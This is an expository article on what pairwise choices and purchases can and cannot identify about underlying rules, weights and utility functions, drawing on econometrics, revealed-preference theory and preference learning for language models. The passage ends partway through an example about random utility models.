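# Inferring Rules from Pairwise Preferences: What Choices Can and Cannot Identify

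## What it means for choices to identify a rule

Inferring a rule from choices means working backwards from what someone picked to the criteria, weights or priorities that could have produced those picks. Economists do this when they infer a shopper's preferences from purchases. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, do it when they watch an agent act and infer the reward it pursues. Developers of language models do it on a large scale when they ask people which of two answers to a prompt is better and train a model on the replies. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) recounts how researchers have used similar questions to learn who should receive a donor kidney, how to share out food among food banks, and whom an automated vehicle should spare.

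A choice is weak evidence for a rule because it shows which option was chosen but not why. Usually several rules would have produced the same choices. More choices can rule out some of these rules, but no number of choices will rule out the rest.

### The basic terms

A *pairwise comparison* is a record of someone's choice between two options. For example, Ann reads two answers about aspirin and picks the first. A *principle* is a single criterion that favours one option of a pair, favours the other, or does not apply. "Prefer the shorter answer" is a principle that does not apply when both answers have the same length.

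Principles can conflict, so a person who holds several also needs a *combining rule*, a procedure that turns the principles' verdicts into one choice. This could be a majority vote, or a priority order in which the highest-ranked principle that applies alone determines the choice. Principles and a combining rule together make a *rule set*, for example "accuracy first, then brevity, then politeness, and a coin toss if none of them applies". Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* that a written list of principles is not yet a decision rule, since two people can accept the whole list and still disagree about what to do when its principles conflict.

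A *utility function* assigns a number to each option, without using principles, so that the person prefers the option with the higher number. If one answer has utility 7 and the other 5, Ann picks the first.

The *fit* of a rule is the share of a person's recorded choices that it reproduces, so a rule that reproduces 45 of Ann's 50 choices has a fit of 90%. Clifford and colleagues compute this share on comparisons they did not use to infer the rule, and call it reconstruction accuracy.

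*Identification* differs from fit because it concerns the data one could have in principle. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, a survey of the term in econometrics, starts from everything that unlimited data of a given kind would reveal. A quantity is identified if that knowledge, together with the model, determines it uniquely. For example, if Ann weighs her criteria and answers without error, comparisons in which only accuracy and brevity conflict identify which of the two carries more weight with her. Lewbel points out that identification always requires a model, even in a pure experiment. By a model he means every assumption about how the data came about. If the data and the assumptions leave a set of possible values instead of one, the quantity is *partially identified*, and *A general theory of identification* (2020) calls that set the identification region.

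When several rules fit the same choices, the remedy depends on the cause. There may be too few comparisons, the rules may be ones that no comparison could distinguish, noise may make many rules fit almost equally well, or an assumption about how the choices arose may be wrong.

### Too few comparisons

Suppose Ann judges pairs of answers on accuracy, brevity and politeness, and gives these criteria positive weights *a*, *b* and *p*. We can write each comparison as three votes in that order, with + if the first answer is better on the criterion, − if the second is better, and 0 if they are equal. For example, (+,−,0) means that the first answer is more accurate, the second is shorter, and they are equally polite. Ann adds the weights of the criteria marked +, subtracts the weights of those marked −, and picks the first answer if the total is positive.

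There are infinitely many possible weights but few distinguishable rules. Three votes can form 27 patterns. Swapping the two answers only flips the signs, so a pattern and its mirror image count as one. Excluding (0,0,0), that leaves 13 patterns.

- In seven of them, such as (+,0,0) or (+,+,0), no criterion opposes another, and the first answer wins whatever the weights.
- Three patterns, such as (+,−,0), set one criterion against one other and reveal which weight is larger.
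- Three more, such as (+,−,−), set one criterion against two and reveal whether its weight exceeds the sum of the others, which can be true only of the largest weight.

So Ann's choices depend on the order of her weights (six possibilities) and on whether the largest exceeds the sum of the other two. If no total is exactly zero, that makes 12 rules.

Now let her choose the first answer in each of the following comparisons.

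| Comparison | What the choice implies | Rules left |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 12 |
| (+,0,0), (0,+,0), (0,0,+) | Each weight is positive, as already assumed | 12 |
| (+,+,−) | *a* + *b* > *p* | 10 |
| (+,−,+) | *a* + *p* > *b* | 8 |
| (+,−,−) | *a* > *b* + *p* | 2 |
| (0,+,−) | *b* > *p* | 1 |

After five comparisons, eight rules still fit every choice. In two of them, accuracy outweighs the other criteria combined. In the other six, no criterion outweighs the others combined, and the weights can be in any order. All eight rules lead to the same choice in nine of the 13 patterns and differ in the other four.

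Any positive weights would have led to three of Ann's first five answers, so an observer learns nothing from those answers about the sizes of her weights. Şimşek, in *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics*, calls this situation dominance. The losing option isn't better on any attribute, so an observer can predict the choice from the signs of the weights alone. In 51 real datasets, with every attribute reduced to two values, an average of about half of all pairs had either dominance or a tie on every attribute. A record of 1,000 comparisons may therefore contain far fewer that give information about the sizes of the weights.

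The solution is more comparisons, and better-chosen ones. Ann's answer to the single question (+,−,−) reduced the number of possible rules from eight to two. If she had picked the second answer, six would have remained, and two or three more questions about the order of the weights would have identified the rule.

### Rules that no comparison separates

One rule is left, and the weights 4, 2 and 1 represent it. Now suppose Ben chooses between two answers without adding anything up. He picks the more accurate one. If they are equally accurate, he picks the shorter one, and if they are also equally short, he picks the more polite one.

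Ann and Ben make the same choice in any comparison of this kind. When accuracy favours one answer, it adds 4 to that answer's total for Ann, and the other two criteria can add at most 2 + 1 = 3 to the other answer's. When accuracy favours neither, brevity adds 2 to the answer it favours, and politeness can add at most 1 to the other. More generally, Şimşek states that a weighted sum and the corresponding priority order always lead to the same decision if attributes take only two values and each weight exceeds the sum of all the smaller ones. Powers of two meet this condition for any number of criteria. *Robust priors for regularized regression* (2020) uses such weights to express "take the best", the psychologists' name for a procedure like Ben's, as a weighted sum.

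Ann's rule and Ben's are thus *observationally equivalent*, a term Dufour and Hsiao (2006) apply to two structures that imply the same distribution of the data. They add that a feature is identifiable if all observationally equivalent structures share it. Here the choices identify the order of the criteria. They do not identify the ratio of the weights, since 100, 10 and 1 lead to the same choices as 4, 2 and 1, or show whether the criteria are weighed or ranked. Further comparisons would not settle either question, however many were made.

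Every priority order over the three criteria produces the same choices as some set of weights, so an observer can never rule out weighing. This accounts for six of the 12 rules. No priority order produces the same choices as any of the other six, so an observer may be able to rule out ranking. For instance, with weights 4, 3 and 2, Ann would side with accuracy against brevity alone and against politeness alone, but not against both together, and no priority order produces that pattern.

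What choices can identify depends on the kind of data collected. Votes record the direction of a difference but not its size. *A characterization of lexicographic preferences* (2021) traces the oddity of a strict priority order to marginal differences, where the smallest advantage on the leading attribute overrides any disadvantage on the rest. Suppose the first answer is better in accuracy by only 0.1 and worse in brevity by a full point. Ann computes 4 × 0.1 − 2 × 1 = −1.6 and picks the second answer, while Ben still picks the first. Response times might also help distinguish the two rules. In *Classifying strategy use in multiattribute subjective choice*, Banavar and Bansak (2026) faced the same ambiguity in survey experiments on political choices and used response times, reasoning that weighing several attributes should take longer than consulting one.

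### Near-equal fit to noisy answers

Ann has made no mistakes so far, but real people make them, and then typically no rule reproduces every choice. We can still pick the rule that fits best, but other rules often fit almost as well.

The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the corresponding *Rashomon set* as

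R(F, θ) = { f ∈ F : L(f) ≤ L(f̂) + θ }.

F is the class of rules under consideration, L(f) is the average loss of rule f on the data, f̂ is the rule in F with the smallest loss, and θ is a margin that the analyst chooses. For choices, L can be the share of comparisons that a rule gets wrong. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) explains that with θ = 0.01, the set contains every rule whose accuracy is within one percentage point of the best. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) gives 1–3% as a typical margin. If the rules can be counted, the analyst can also report the Rashomon ratio, which is the share of the class in the set. After Ann's first five answers, with θ = 0, this ratio was 8/12.

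Noise enlarges the set. Suppose Ann makes 200 comparisons and the best of the 12 rules, with weights 4, 2 and 1, reproduces 150 of them. A margin of 0.02 then admits every rule that reproduces at least 146. The rule with weights 4, 1 and 2 differs from the best one only where accuracy is equal and brevity conflicts with politeness. If only four of Ann's comparisons are like this, the two rules can differ by at most four correct predictions, so the second rule is in the set however she answered those four.

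These two rules are not observationally equivalent. A researcher can tell them apart by collecting several hundred comparisons on which they disagree, if Ann's slips are random and rare enough for her usual choice to be clear. Collecting more comparisons in the old proportions would also eventually reveal the better rule, but the gap in accuracy would stay within the margin because the rules would rarely disagree.

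Semenova and colleagues see a large Rashomon set mostly as an opportunity, because if many models predict well, there is a good chance that one of them is also simple or fair. That is reasonable when the goal is prediction, as they say it usually is. But a large set is a problem for someone who wants to know which rule Ann follows, because many different rules predict her choices well.

Clifford and colleagues used two different language models to extract written principles from the same dataset of conversations, following the same procedure. The resulting lists reproduced 65.7% and 66.0% of the held-back choices, but one focused on matters such as understanding the user's concern, while the other included items such as practical advice on cash flow. The researchers picked this pair of runs because the scores matched so closely, so the example shows that different lists can reproduce choices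 about equally well, but not how often this happens.

Noise also makes weighing hard to distinguish from ranking where the two are not strictly equivalent. When Şimşek fitted weighted rules to the two-valued versions of the 51 datasets, on average only 17% of the fitted rules had weights that met the condition for exact equivalence. But the most heavily weighted attribute on which two objects differed led to the same decision as the full weighted sum in 93% of pairs on average. If the record contained a few errors, an observer would struggle to identify the 7% of pairs on which the two methods disagree.

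### A wrong assumption about how the choices arise

The count of 12 depends on the assumptions that Ann has weights, applies them to one pair at a time, and gives the result as her answer. If any of these is false, a rule can fit her choices well without being the one she uses, and an analyst who starts from a different assumption will infer a different rule from the same choices.

Flanigan and Si study two such failures. Some of a person's priorities concern how a decision rule behaves as a whole. For example, someone may want an automated system not to disproportionately harm protected groups. Whether a particular decision is acceptable then depends on what the system does in all the other cases, and a question about one case cannot contain that information. Flanigan and Si show that, for the most strongly global priorities, such questions cannot even reveal whether the priority exists,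 even if the learner knows in advance that it might. This is another instance of observational equivalence, but an analyst who assumes that each case stands alone will not notice it.

The other failure comes from forcing people to answer. A person asked whether a runaway trolley should spare 1,000 people or her own mother may have no settled answer, but she will still click on something. Suppose Ann is similarly torn over (+,−,−) and picks the first answer because it is listed first. The analyst concludes that accuracy outweighs brevity and politeness combined, and rules out six of the eight remaining rules, possibly including hers. Repeated questions won't expose the mistake if she resolves every such conflict the same way.

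Standard methods treat hesitation as noise. In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of choosing one option over another is a logistic function of the difference in their utilities, which implies that a person who wavers values the two options about equally. Flanigan and Si show that this model and its relatives are the special case of their own model in which both complications are absent. They suggest letting people report that they cannot decide, and in their simulations these reports considerably reduced the number of questions a learner needed.

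### When the ambiguity matters

When several rules fit the choices, the ambiguity matters only if the rules lead to different results in the intended use. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) make this point about reward functions in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, and it also applies to Ann and Ben. Either rule can be used to predict choices in further pairs described by the same three votes, because both give the same predictions. Even the eight rules left after five comparisons were interchangeable for anyone who would encounter only the nine patterns on which they agree.

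Explaining a choice requires more than predicting it. When Ann and Ben each prefer a long but accurate answer to a short one, Ann has considered brevity but given accuracy more weight, while Ben has not considered brevity at all. Banavar and Bansak ask how a weighted rule whose minor attributes never change the outcome really differs from a rule that excludes them. Both rules predict the same choices of this kind, but one of them is wrong about whether the person considered brevity.

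New kinds of cases can distinguish rules that previously led to the same choices. Suppose we add a fourth criterion, the quality of the sources, which Ann weights at 1.5 and Ben ranks last. When the first answer is more accurate and the second is better in every other respect, Ann compares 4 with 2 + 1 + 1.5 = 4.5 and picks the second. Ben picks the first. So would a third person with weights of 10, 2 and 1 for the original criteria and 1.5 for sources, although her choices matched Ann's when there were only three criteria. She and Ann now differ because of the ratios of their weights, which the earlier choices could not identify.

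Editing a rule carries the same risk. Suppose a developer has built one of these inferred rules into an automated judge and wants politeness to matter more. If the judge adds up weights, raising politeness from 1 to 3 means that brevity and politeness together (2 + 3 = 5) now outweigh accuracy. If it follows a priority order, accuracy still comes first after politeness is moved above brevity. Removing accuracy instead would be safe, since brevity prevails over politeness under both rules.

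## Proofs about definite choices and the utility function behind them

To predict Ann's choices, an observer only had to find out how she combines three known criteria. Economists who study shopping usually have no list of criteria. They know what goods cost and what someone bought, and they look for a utility function that could have led to those purchases. In the classic version of the problem, the shopper makes no mistakes, so she always picks a bundle she likes at least as much as any other she can afford.

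### From purchases to a utility function

Samuelson wanted to avoid starting from utility, and complained that even the most modern analysis still showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept". In 1938 he proposed a condition on purchases alone. If a shopper buys bundle *x* when she could have afforded bundle *y*, economists call *x* *revealed preferred* to *y*. Samuelson's *weak axiom* is that if *x* is revealed preferred to a different bundle *y*, then *y* is never revealed preferred to *x*.

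Suppose Clara buys rice and beans in each of two weeks, and the prices differ between the weeks. We write (3, 5) for three kilos of rice and five of beans.

| Week | Rice, per kilo | Beans, per kilo | Bought | Spent | Cost of the other week's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €2 | €1 | (3, 5) | €11 | €10 |
| 2 | €1 | €2 | (4, 2) | €8 | €13 |

In week 1 Clara could have bought (4, 2) for €10, so (3, 5) is revealed preferred to it. In week 2 she bought (4, 2), but (3, 5) would have cost more than she spent. Her purchases therefore satisfy the weak axiom.

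With three or more goods, purchases can satisfy the weak axiom and still contradict each other. Dan has €2 a day and buys one piece of fruit.

| Day | Apple | Pear | Melon | Bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €2 | €1 | €3 | Apple |
| 2 | €3 | €2 | €1 | Pear |
| 3 | €1 | €3 | €2 | Melon |

Dan's purchases reveal a preference for the apple over the pear, the pear over the melon, and the melon over the apple. No two days' purchases conflict, but no utility function can represent all three preferences because they form a cycle. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker proposed the *strong axiom*, which rules out such cycles of any length.

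Mas-Colell, Sonnenschein and Kihlstrom (1976), in *The Demand Theory of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference*, related both axioms to how demand responds to prices. The strong axiom requires a symmetry that the weak one does not. If we compensate a shopper for each price rise, a small rise in the price of rice must change her demand for beans by as much as an equal rise in the price of beans changes her demand for rice. With two goods this symmetry holds automatically, which is why Dan's example needs a third.

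In 1967, Sydney Afriat found the exact condition for a finite list of purchases, as Malhotra, Kübler and Polemarchakis recount in *Exact inference from finite market data* (2021). His condition, the *generalized axiom*, allows for ties by forbidding a cycle only if at least one of the rejected bundles was strictly cheaper than the bundle bought in its place. Dan's cycle breaks this axiom too, since he rejected a cheaper fruit every day.

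Afriat's theorem also provides a way to construct the utility function. Give each purchase *t* a utility level U*t* and a positive number λ*t*, which we can think of as the utility of one more euro at that moment. Then require, for every pair of purchases *s* and *t*,

U*s* ≤ U*t* + λ*t* × (cost of bundle *s* at the prices of *t* − cost of bundle *t* at those prices).

If bundle *s* would have been cheaper than bundle *t* when *t* was bought, its utility must be lower by at least λ*t* for each euro saved. If *s* would have been more expensive, its utility may be higher, but by at most λ*t* for each extra euro. By Afriat's theorem, numbers that satisfy all these inequalities exist exactly when the purchases satisfy the generalized axiom.

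Clara's two purchases give two inequalities:

- U₂ ≤ U₁ − λ₁, because (4, 2) would have been €1 cheaper in week 1
- U₁ ≤ U₂ + 5λ₂, because (3, 5) would have been €5 dearer in week 2

One solution is U₁ = 2, U₂ = 1 and λ₁ = λ₂ = 1. To get the utility of any other bundle, we compute the right-hand side of the inequality for each purchase and take the smallest result. For *r* kilos of rice and *b* of beans, that is

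U(*r*, *b*) = min{2 + (2*r* + *b* − 11), 1 + (*r* + 2*b* − 8)} = min{2*r* + *b* − 9, *r* + 2*b* − 7}.

This function gives (3, 5) a utility of 2 and (4, 2) a utility of 1, and it explains both purchases. Any bundle that cost at most €11 in week 1 has a first term of at most 2, so Clara could not have done better than (3, 5). Similarly, any bundle within her week 2 budget has a second term of at most 1, so she could not have done better than (4, 2).

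A function of this kind is always concave, so further equal additions to a bundle never add more utility than earlier ones did. If some utility function fits a finite list of purchases by a shopper who always wants more, a concave one fits too, so the list can't show that her true utility function isn't concave.

### What the numbers mean

Utility values other than 2 and 1 would explain Clara's purchases equally well. If we cube every value of U, the two bundles get 8 and 1, and the new function leads to the same purchases at any prices. Any other transformation that keeps larger numbers larger also leaves her purchases unchanged. Economists call such a utility function *ordinal*, because only the order of its values matters. We cannot conclude from U that Clara likes (3, 5) twice as much as (4, 2), or that the difference between them is large.

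Choices between lotteries reveal more. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that if someone's preferences between lotteries meet a few conditions, she ranks lotteries by the probability-weighted average of the utilities of their prizes. The most important condition, independence, is that if she prefers one lottery to another, she must still prefer it after we mix each with the same third lottery in the same proportion. Her preferences then determine her utilities up to the choice of zero point and unit, which is also all that differs between the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. Economists call this *cardinal* utility.

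Suppose Clara prefers a bicycle to a radio and a radio to nothing. We can set the utility of nothing at 0 and that of the bicycle at 1. If she is indifferent between the radio and a 70% chance of the bicycle, the radio has a utility of 0.7. Cubing the utilities no longer works, because it would lower the radio's to 0.343. Clara would then give up the radio for a 50% chance of the bicycle, which she actually refuses to do.

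A series of choices can narrow down the point of indifference, which a single choice does not show. If Clara takes the radio over a 50% chance but prefers a 75% chance to the radio, the radio's utility lies between 0.5 and 0.75. Each further question at the midpoint halves the interval, so ten questions in all determine the utility to within 0.001. The result reflects her attitude to risk as well as her liking for radios, and it depends on the independence condition.

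### What all the fitting functions agree on

Cubing U changes its values but not Clara's ranking of bundles. Other functions also fit her purchases but rank some bundles differently. Varian (1982), in *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis*, showed how to recover preferences and forecast demand without assuming a particular formula for utility. His approach puts bounds on what the purchases imply by separating the rankings shared by every function that fits them from the rankings they leave undetermined.

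Clara must rank (3, 5) above everything else she could have bought for €11 in week 1. She must also rank it above (7, 0), even though that bundle would have cost €14 that week, because in week 2 (7, 0) cost only €7 and she bought (4, 2) instead, which she ranks below (3, 5). If she always wants more food, she ranks bundles with more of both goods, such as (4, 6), above (3, 5).

Her purchases do not settle how (8, 1) compares with (3, 5). She could not afford (8, 1) in either week, and it contains more rice but fewer beans. U gives it a utility of 3, above the 2 for (3, 5). But we could also have solved Afriat's inequalities with λ₂ = 1/4, which gives

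V(*r*, *b*) = min{2*r* + *b* − 9, 1 + (*r* + 2*b* − 8)/4}.

V also assigns her two purchases utilities of 2 and 1 and explains both, but it assigns (8, 1) only 1.5. A later purchase could reveal this difference between U and V, unlike the difference between U and its cube.

Direct comparisons can also leave several rankings possible. Four options *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* have 24 possible rankings without ties. If someone chooses *a* over *b* and *c* over *d*, six remain: *abcd*, *acbd*, *acdb*, *cabd*, *cadb* and *cdab*. All six agree on those two pairs and on no others. Five of them put *a* above *d*, but the sixth, *cdab*, fits her answers equally well. If she then chooses *b* over *c*, only *abcd* remains, whereas choosing *c* over *b* leaves five rankings. With well-chosen questions, identifying the ranking takes three more answers in the worst case.

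### Whether more comparisons close the gap

Four options form only six pairs, so an observer can ask about all of them. There are infinitely many bundles of rice and beans, so no finite questionnaire can cover every pair. We can still ask whether the preferences that fit the answers get closer to the true preference as more answers come in.

Finitely many choices may not reveal a ranking that infinitely many would. *Preference Identification* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2017) describes someone who chooses between numbers from 0 to 1 and always takes the larger. The observer knows her preference is continuous, meaning that if she strictly prefers one option to another, she still does after any small enough change to either or both. The questions gradually cover every pair of fractions strictly between 0 and 1. From the full infinite set of answers, the observer could conclude that she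 ranks 1 at least as high as 0. But after any finite number of answers, some continuous preference fits them all and ranks 0 above 1.

The three economists also prove more generally that, whatever the person's continuous preference over bundles is, the observer can keep choosing continuous preferences that fit all the answers so far and still approach complete indifference between all options. This is possible because a utility function can rank the tested options correctly and still swing up and down between them, and more questions make these swings narrower but never remove them.

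If we assume that the person wants more of every good, these swings cannot occur, as Malhotra and colleagues show in a short proof. Suppose Clara prefers (3, 5) to (8, 1), but the questionnaire never includes that pair. If her preference is continuous and the questions are varied enough, she will eventually face a choice like (2.9, 4.9) against (8.1, 1.1), and she will choose the first. Since (3, 5) has more of both goods than the bundle she chose, and (8, 1) has less of both than the one she rejected, any preference that favors more of every good and fits her answer must rank (3, 5) above (8, 1).

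*Preference Identification* covers some cases where people do not agree on what counts as more, such as lotteries over places at different schools. *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (2021), by the same three economists, gives a general theorem with three assumptions:

- The options form a mathematically well-behaved space. Bundles of goods, lotteries and plans for consumption over time all qualify.
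- The questions eventually come as close as we like to every option, and cover every pair of the options that they use.
- The observer considers only *locally strict* preferences, and the set of them is *closed*.

A preference is locally strict if, whenever *x* is at least as good as *y*, we can find options as close as we like to *x* and *y* such that the one near *x* is strictly better than the one near *y*. This rules out regions in which all options are equally good. A set of preferences is closed if every convergent sequence of preferences in the set has its limit in the set.

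Under these assumptions, if some preference in the set fits the answers at every stage, the observer's estimates converge to the same limit whichever fitting preference the observer picks at each stage. If the person has a true preference in the set, that preference is the limit. So for any two options that she strictly ranks, the observer's estimate will eventually rank them correctly. The theorem does not require transitive preferences. It applies to preferences for more of every good if they satisfy a weak form of transitivity. It also applies to expected-utility preferences over lotteries, including lotteries over schools, as long as the person isn't indifferent between all the prizes.

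Convergence can fail if the set isn't closed. Suppose the person who prefers larger numbers is never asked about 0 itself. A utility function that starts at 1, drops to 0 at the number 0.01 and then climbs back to 1 fits every answer about numbers of at least 0.01. When the questions get down to 0.001, the observer can move the low point there, and so on. All these functions represent locally strict preferences, but in the limit 0 is exactly as good as every other number, so the observer never learns that it is the worst option.

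*Recovering Utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023) shows that finding the preference does not guarantee finding a utility function. Suppose an observer already knows how Clara ranks every lottery over nothing, the radio and the bicycle. Utilities of 0, 0.7 and 1 represent her preference, but so do 1, 1.0007 and 1.001. If he keeps shrinking the differences as more answers come in, his utilities approach the same number for every prize, which would mean that Clara doesn't care what she gets. The paper shows that this can happen even if he standardises the overall size of the utilities.

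Their solution for lotteries over money is to fix the utility of the smallest payoff at 0 and that of the largest at 1. To find the utility of a payoff in between, they compare it with a lottery that pays either the largest or the smallest payoff. The utility is the chance of winning the largest at which the person finds the two equally good, and it can be inferred from her choices. If she never prefers a clearly worse lottery, and the estimated preferences converge to hers, the estimated utilities converge to hers too. In standard models, the same approach can also recover her beliefs about events with unknown probabilities when the outcome depends on them.

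### Purchases and an untestable assumption

Purchases are less direct evidence than comparisons, because a shopper chooses from everything she can afford instead of from a pair. Economists represent her preferences as indifference curves, each joining bundles of goods she likes equally. A purchase typically reveals the slope of the curve at the bundle she bought, but not the rest of the curve.

*The Recoverability of Consumers' Preferences from Market Demand Behavior* (Mas-Colell, 1977) shows that knowing what someone would buy at all prices and incomes identifies her preference if that preference is continuous, favours more of every good, is strictly convex and is *Lipschitzian*. Strict convexity means that a mixture of two equally good bundles is better than either. The Lipschitz condition means that, within any bounded region, the gap between two neighbouring indifference curves can be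 wider in one place than in another only by a limited factor.

Without conditions like these, two different preferences can lead to the same purchases. Chambers and colleagues cite an example by Lloyd Shapley in which the indifference curves of two preferences have the same slope at every observed bundle. They point out that direct comparisons would distinguish the two preferences, so the ambiguity comes from the purchase data, not the preferences.

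Malhotra and colleagues extend Mas-Colell's result to finite data. Suppose Clara's preference meets his four conditions and we observe her purchases at an increasingly varied set of prices. For any two bundles that she strictly ranks, a finite number of purchases will reveal which one she prefers. That number depends on the pair, and however many purchases we have seen, there are some pairs for which we still can't tell. With enough purchases, we can also predict what she will buy at new prices to within any margin we choose.

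The Lipschitz condition is essential to this result, and finite data cannot test it. The authors find this surprising. An observer needs the condition to guarantee that every open pair will eventually close. If it fails, some pairs may stay open forever, and he cannot distinguish them from pairs that would close after more purchases. He can still trust the inferences he has already made. If Clara wants more of both goods, her two purchases show that she prefers (3, 5) to (7, 0) whether or not her preference is Lipschitzian.

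### Stable and consistent choosers

All these proofs assume that one preference governs every choice. Purchases can contradict this assumption, as Dan's did, but Afriat's test only gives a pass or a fail. One measure of the size of a violation, which builds on work by Afriat and Varian, is the share of their money that shoppers would have to waste for their purchases to be consistent. Each day Dan spent €2 and passed over a €1 fruit that he seemed to prefer. His purchases are consistent only if we allow him to waste half his money. Real shoppers may be much more consistent. Varian (1990), in *Goodness-of-Fit for Revealed Preference Tests*, calculated a measure of violation for 38 consumers and found their choices very close to those of perfect optimisers.

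A good score is weak evidence if the purchases had little chance of conflicting. If prices stay the same and only income changes, a shopper who spends all her money cannot fail the test, whatever she buys. Her budget lines for the two weeks never cross, so in the lower-income week she cannot afford what she buys in the higher-income week, and the two choices cannot conflict.

A change of taste can also go unnoticed. Suppose Clara stopped liking beans between the two weeks. Her purchases would still pass, but the conclusion that she prefers (3, 5) to (7, 0) would combine a choice from before the change with one from after it. By week 2 she might well prefer (7, 0). The observer would have inferred a ranking she never held at any one time.

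Some economists doubt that people have preferences about pairs they never face. For preferences that favour more of every good, Chambers and colleagues prove a version of their result that does not assume a true preference exists. As the answers accumulate, either no such preference eventually fits them all, or the ones that fit become more and more alike.

People may fail these tests because they draw up a shortlist and then pick from it, or because they make random mistakes. *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* allows for mistakes as long as the person is more likely to choose the option she prefers than the other one. If the questions are drawn at random and almost never involve a tie, the preference that contradicts the fewest answers converges to hers under the first and third assumptions above. Chambers and colleagues also calculate how many answers are enough to estimate preferences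 over lotteries. With three prizes and a probability of mistakes that stays clearly below one half, their bound grows with the sixteenth power of the required precision, so halving the allowed error in the estimated utilities multiplies the bound by 65,536. This is a worst-case guarantee, so a real experiment may need far fewer answers.

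## Proofs about choice frequencies, strength of preference and mixed groups

A person's mistakes can be evidence about her preferences. Suppose Emma answers the same questions many times, and picks soup over salad 95% of the time but salad over pasta only 55% of the time. She seems to prefer soup to salad more strongly than she prefers salad to pasta. To say how much more strongly, we need an assumption about how her mistakes arise.

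### Two models of noisy choice

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone suggested that an option's appeal varies from moment to moment around a fixed average, and that people pick whichever option appeals more when they are asked. If the variation is normally distributed, independent for each option and has the same standard deviation *s* for all of them, then

P(*a* over *b*) = Φ((*u*(*a*) − *u*(*b*)) / (*s*√2)).

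Here *u*(*a*) and *u*(*b*) are the average appeals, which serve as utilities, and Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. The √2 appears because the appeal of both options varies.

The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, uses a logistic curve instead:

P(*a* over *b*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*u*(*a*) − *u*(*b*))/*s*)).

Again *s* measures the noise, and analysts usually set it to 1. The odds of choosing *a* over *b* are then e raised to the difference in utilities. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) point out in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* that this is also the Luce choice rule, under which people choose each option with probability proportional to its positive weight.

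### What the frequencies identify

Suppose Emma picks *a* over *b* 73.1% of the time. The odds are 2.72 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 2.72 is 1, so under the Bradley-Terry model with *s* = 1 the utility of *a* exceeds that of *b* by 1. Adding 10 to both utilities would not change the odds. Dumoulin and colleagues prove that if every pair has some chance of being compared and the model is correct, unlimited data identify all the utilities except for a constant that can be added to all of them.

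The data need not include every pair, but a chain of comparisons must connect all the options. If Emma compares only *a* with *b* and *c* with *d*, we learn two differences but not how *a* compares with *c*. If she also compares *b* with *c*, we can add up the differences along the chain to find out. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) that, with limited data, the quality of these connections also affects how quickly the estimates improve.

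The method works only if people sometimes make mistakes. If Emma always picks *a* over *b*, the data show only that the difference in utility is large compared with the noise, because any finite difference would lead her to pick *b* occasionally.

Choice frequencies cannot separate the scale of utility from the amount of noise. A difference of 1 with *s* = 1 leads to the same frequency as a difference of 2 with *s* = 2. If Emma picks *a* 60% of the time and Finn picks it 90% of the time, Finn may care more, or he may choose more carefully. For one person, we can still say that one difference is twice another if all her choices are equally noisy, but not if she finds long answers harder to compare than short ones.

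The estimates also depend on the assumed curve. Suppose Emma picks *a* over *b* and *b* over *c* 73.1% of the time each. On the logistic curve, 73.1% corresponds to a difference of 1, so *a* and *c* differ by 2, and she should pick *a* over *c* 88.1% of the time. On the normal curve, 73.1% corresponds to a difference of 0.616 standard deviations, and doubling that gives 89.1%. Even if we knew the first two frequencies exactly, we would need about 4,000 comparisons of *a* and *c* before this gap of one percentage point reached two standard errors.

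This gap is too small to matter for many purposes, but it grows for rare events. An option four such steps above another would lose 1.8% of the time under the logistic curve and 0.7% under the normal one. If we know only that the curve rises and is the same for every pair, we can still tell which of two differences is larger, but not by how much.

Some frequencies fit neither model. Suppose Emma picks *a* over *b*, *b* over *c* and *c* over *a* 70% of the time each. If each pair is compared equally often, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model gives all three options the same utility and so predicts 50% for every pair. Pukdee and colleagues prove that fitting the model always finds the Bradley-Terry probabilities closest to the observed ones, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. An analyst can always report the frequencies themselves without fitting such a model.

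### Groups whose members disagree

Conflicting answers may also come from different people, each of whom is consistent. The *random utility model* covers this case by assuming a fixed distribution of utility functions. The share of people who choose an option from a menu is then the share whose utility function ranks it highest there. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) credits this definition to Block and Marschak (1960). The same mathematics describes one person whose preference changes between occasions.

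Different groups can have the same frequencies. We write *abc* for a person who ranks *a* first and *c* last.

| Group | *a* over *b* | *b* over *c* | *a* over *c* | First choice among all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half *abc*, half *cba* | 50% | 50% | 50% | *a* 50%, *c* 50% |
| Half *acb*, half *bca* | 50% | 50% | 50% | *a* 50%, *b* 50% |

If each person answers only one question, no number of pairwise comparisons could distinguish these groups from each other or from people who toss a coin every time. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to any of these data would give the three options equal scores.

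First choices from all three options settle the matter. Anyone who picks *a* from {*a*, *b*} but would not pick it from {*a*, *b*, *c*} must rank the options *cab*. So the share of people with that ranking is

P(*a* from {*a*, *b*}) − P(*a* from {*a*, *b*, *c*}).

In both groups this is 50% − 50% = 0. We can calculate the shares of the other five rankings in the same way. Block and Marschak extended such differences to any number of options and showed that none can be negative under a random utility model. In 1978 Jean-Claude Falmagne proved the converse, that if none is negative, some random utility model fits the data.

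With four options, first choices from every possible menu may not be enough. Peter Fishburn's standard example, from 1998, compares these two groups:

- half *abcd* and half *badc*
- half *abdc* and half *bacd*

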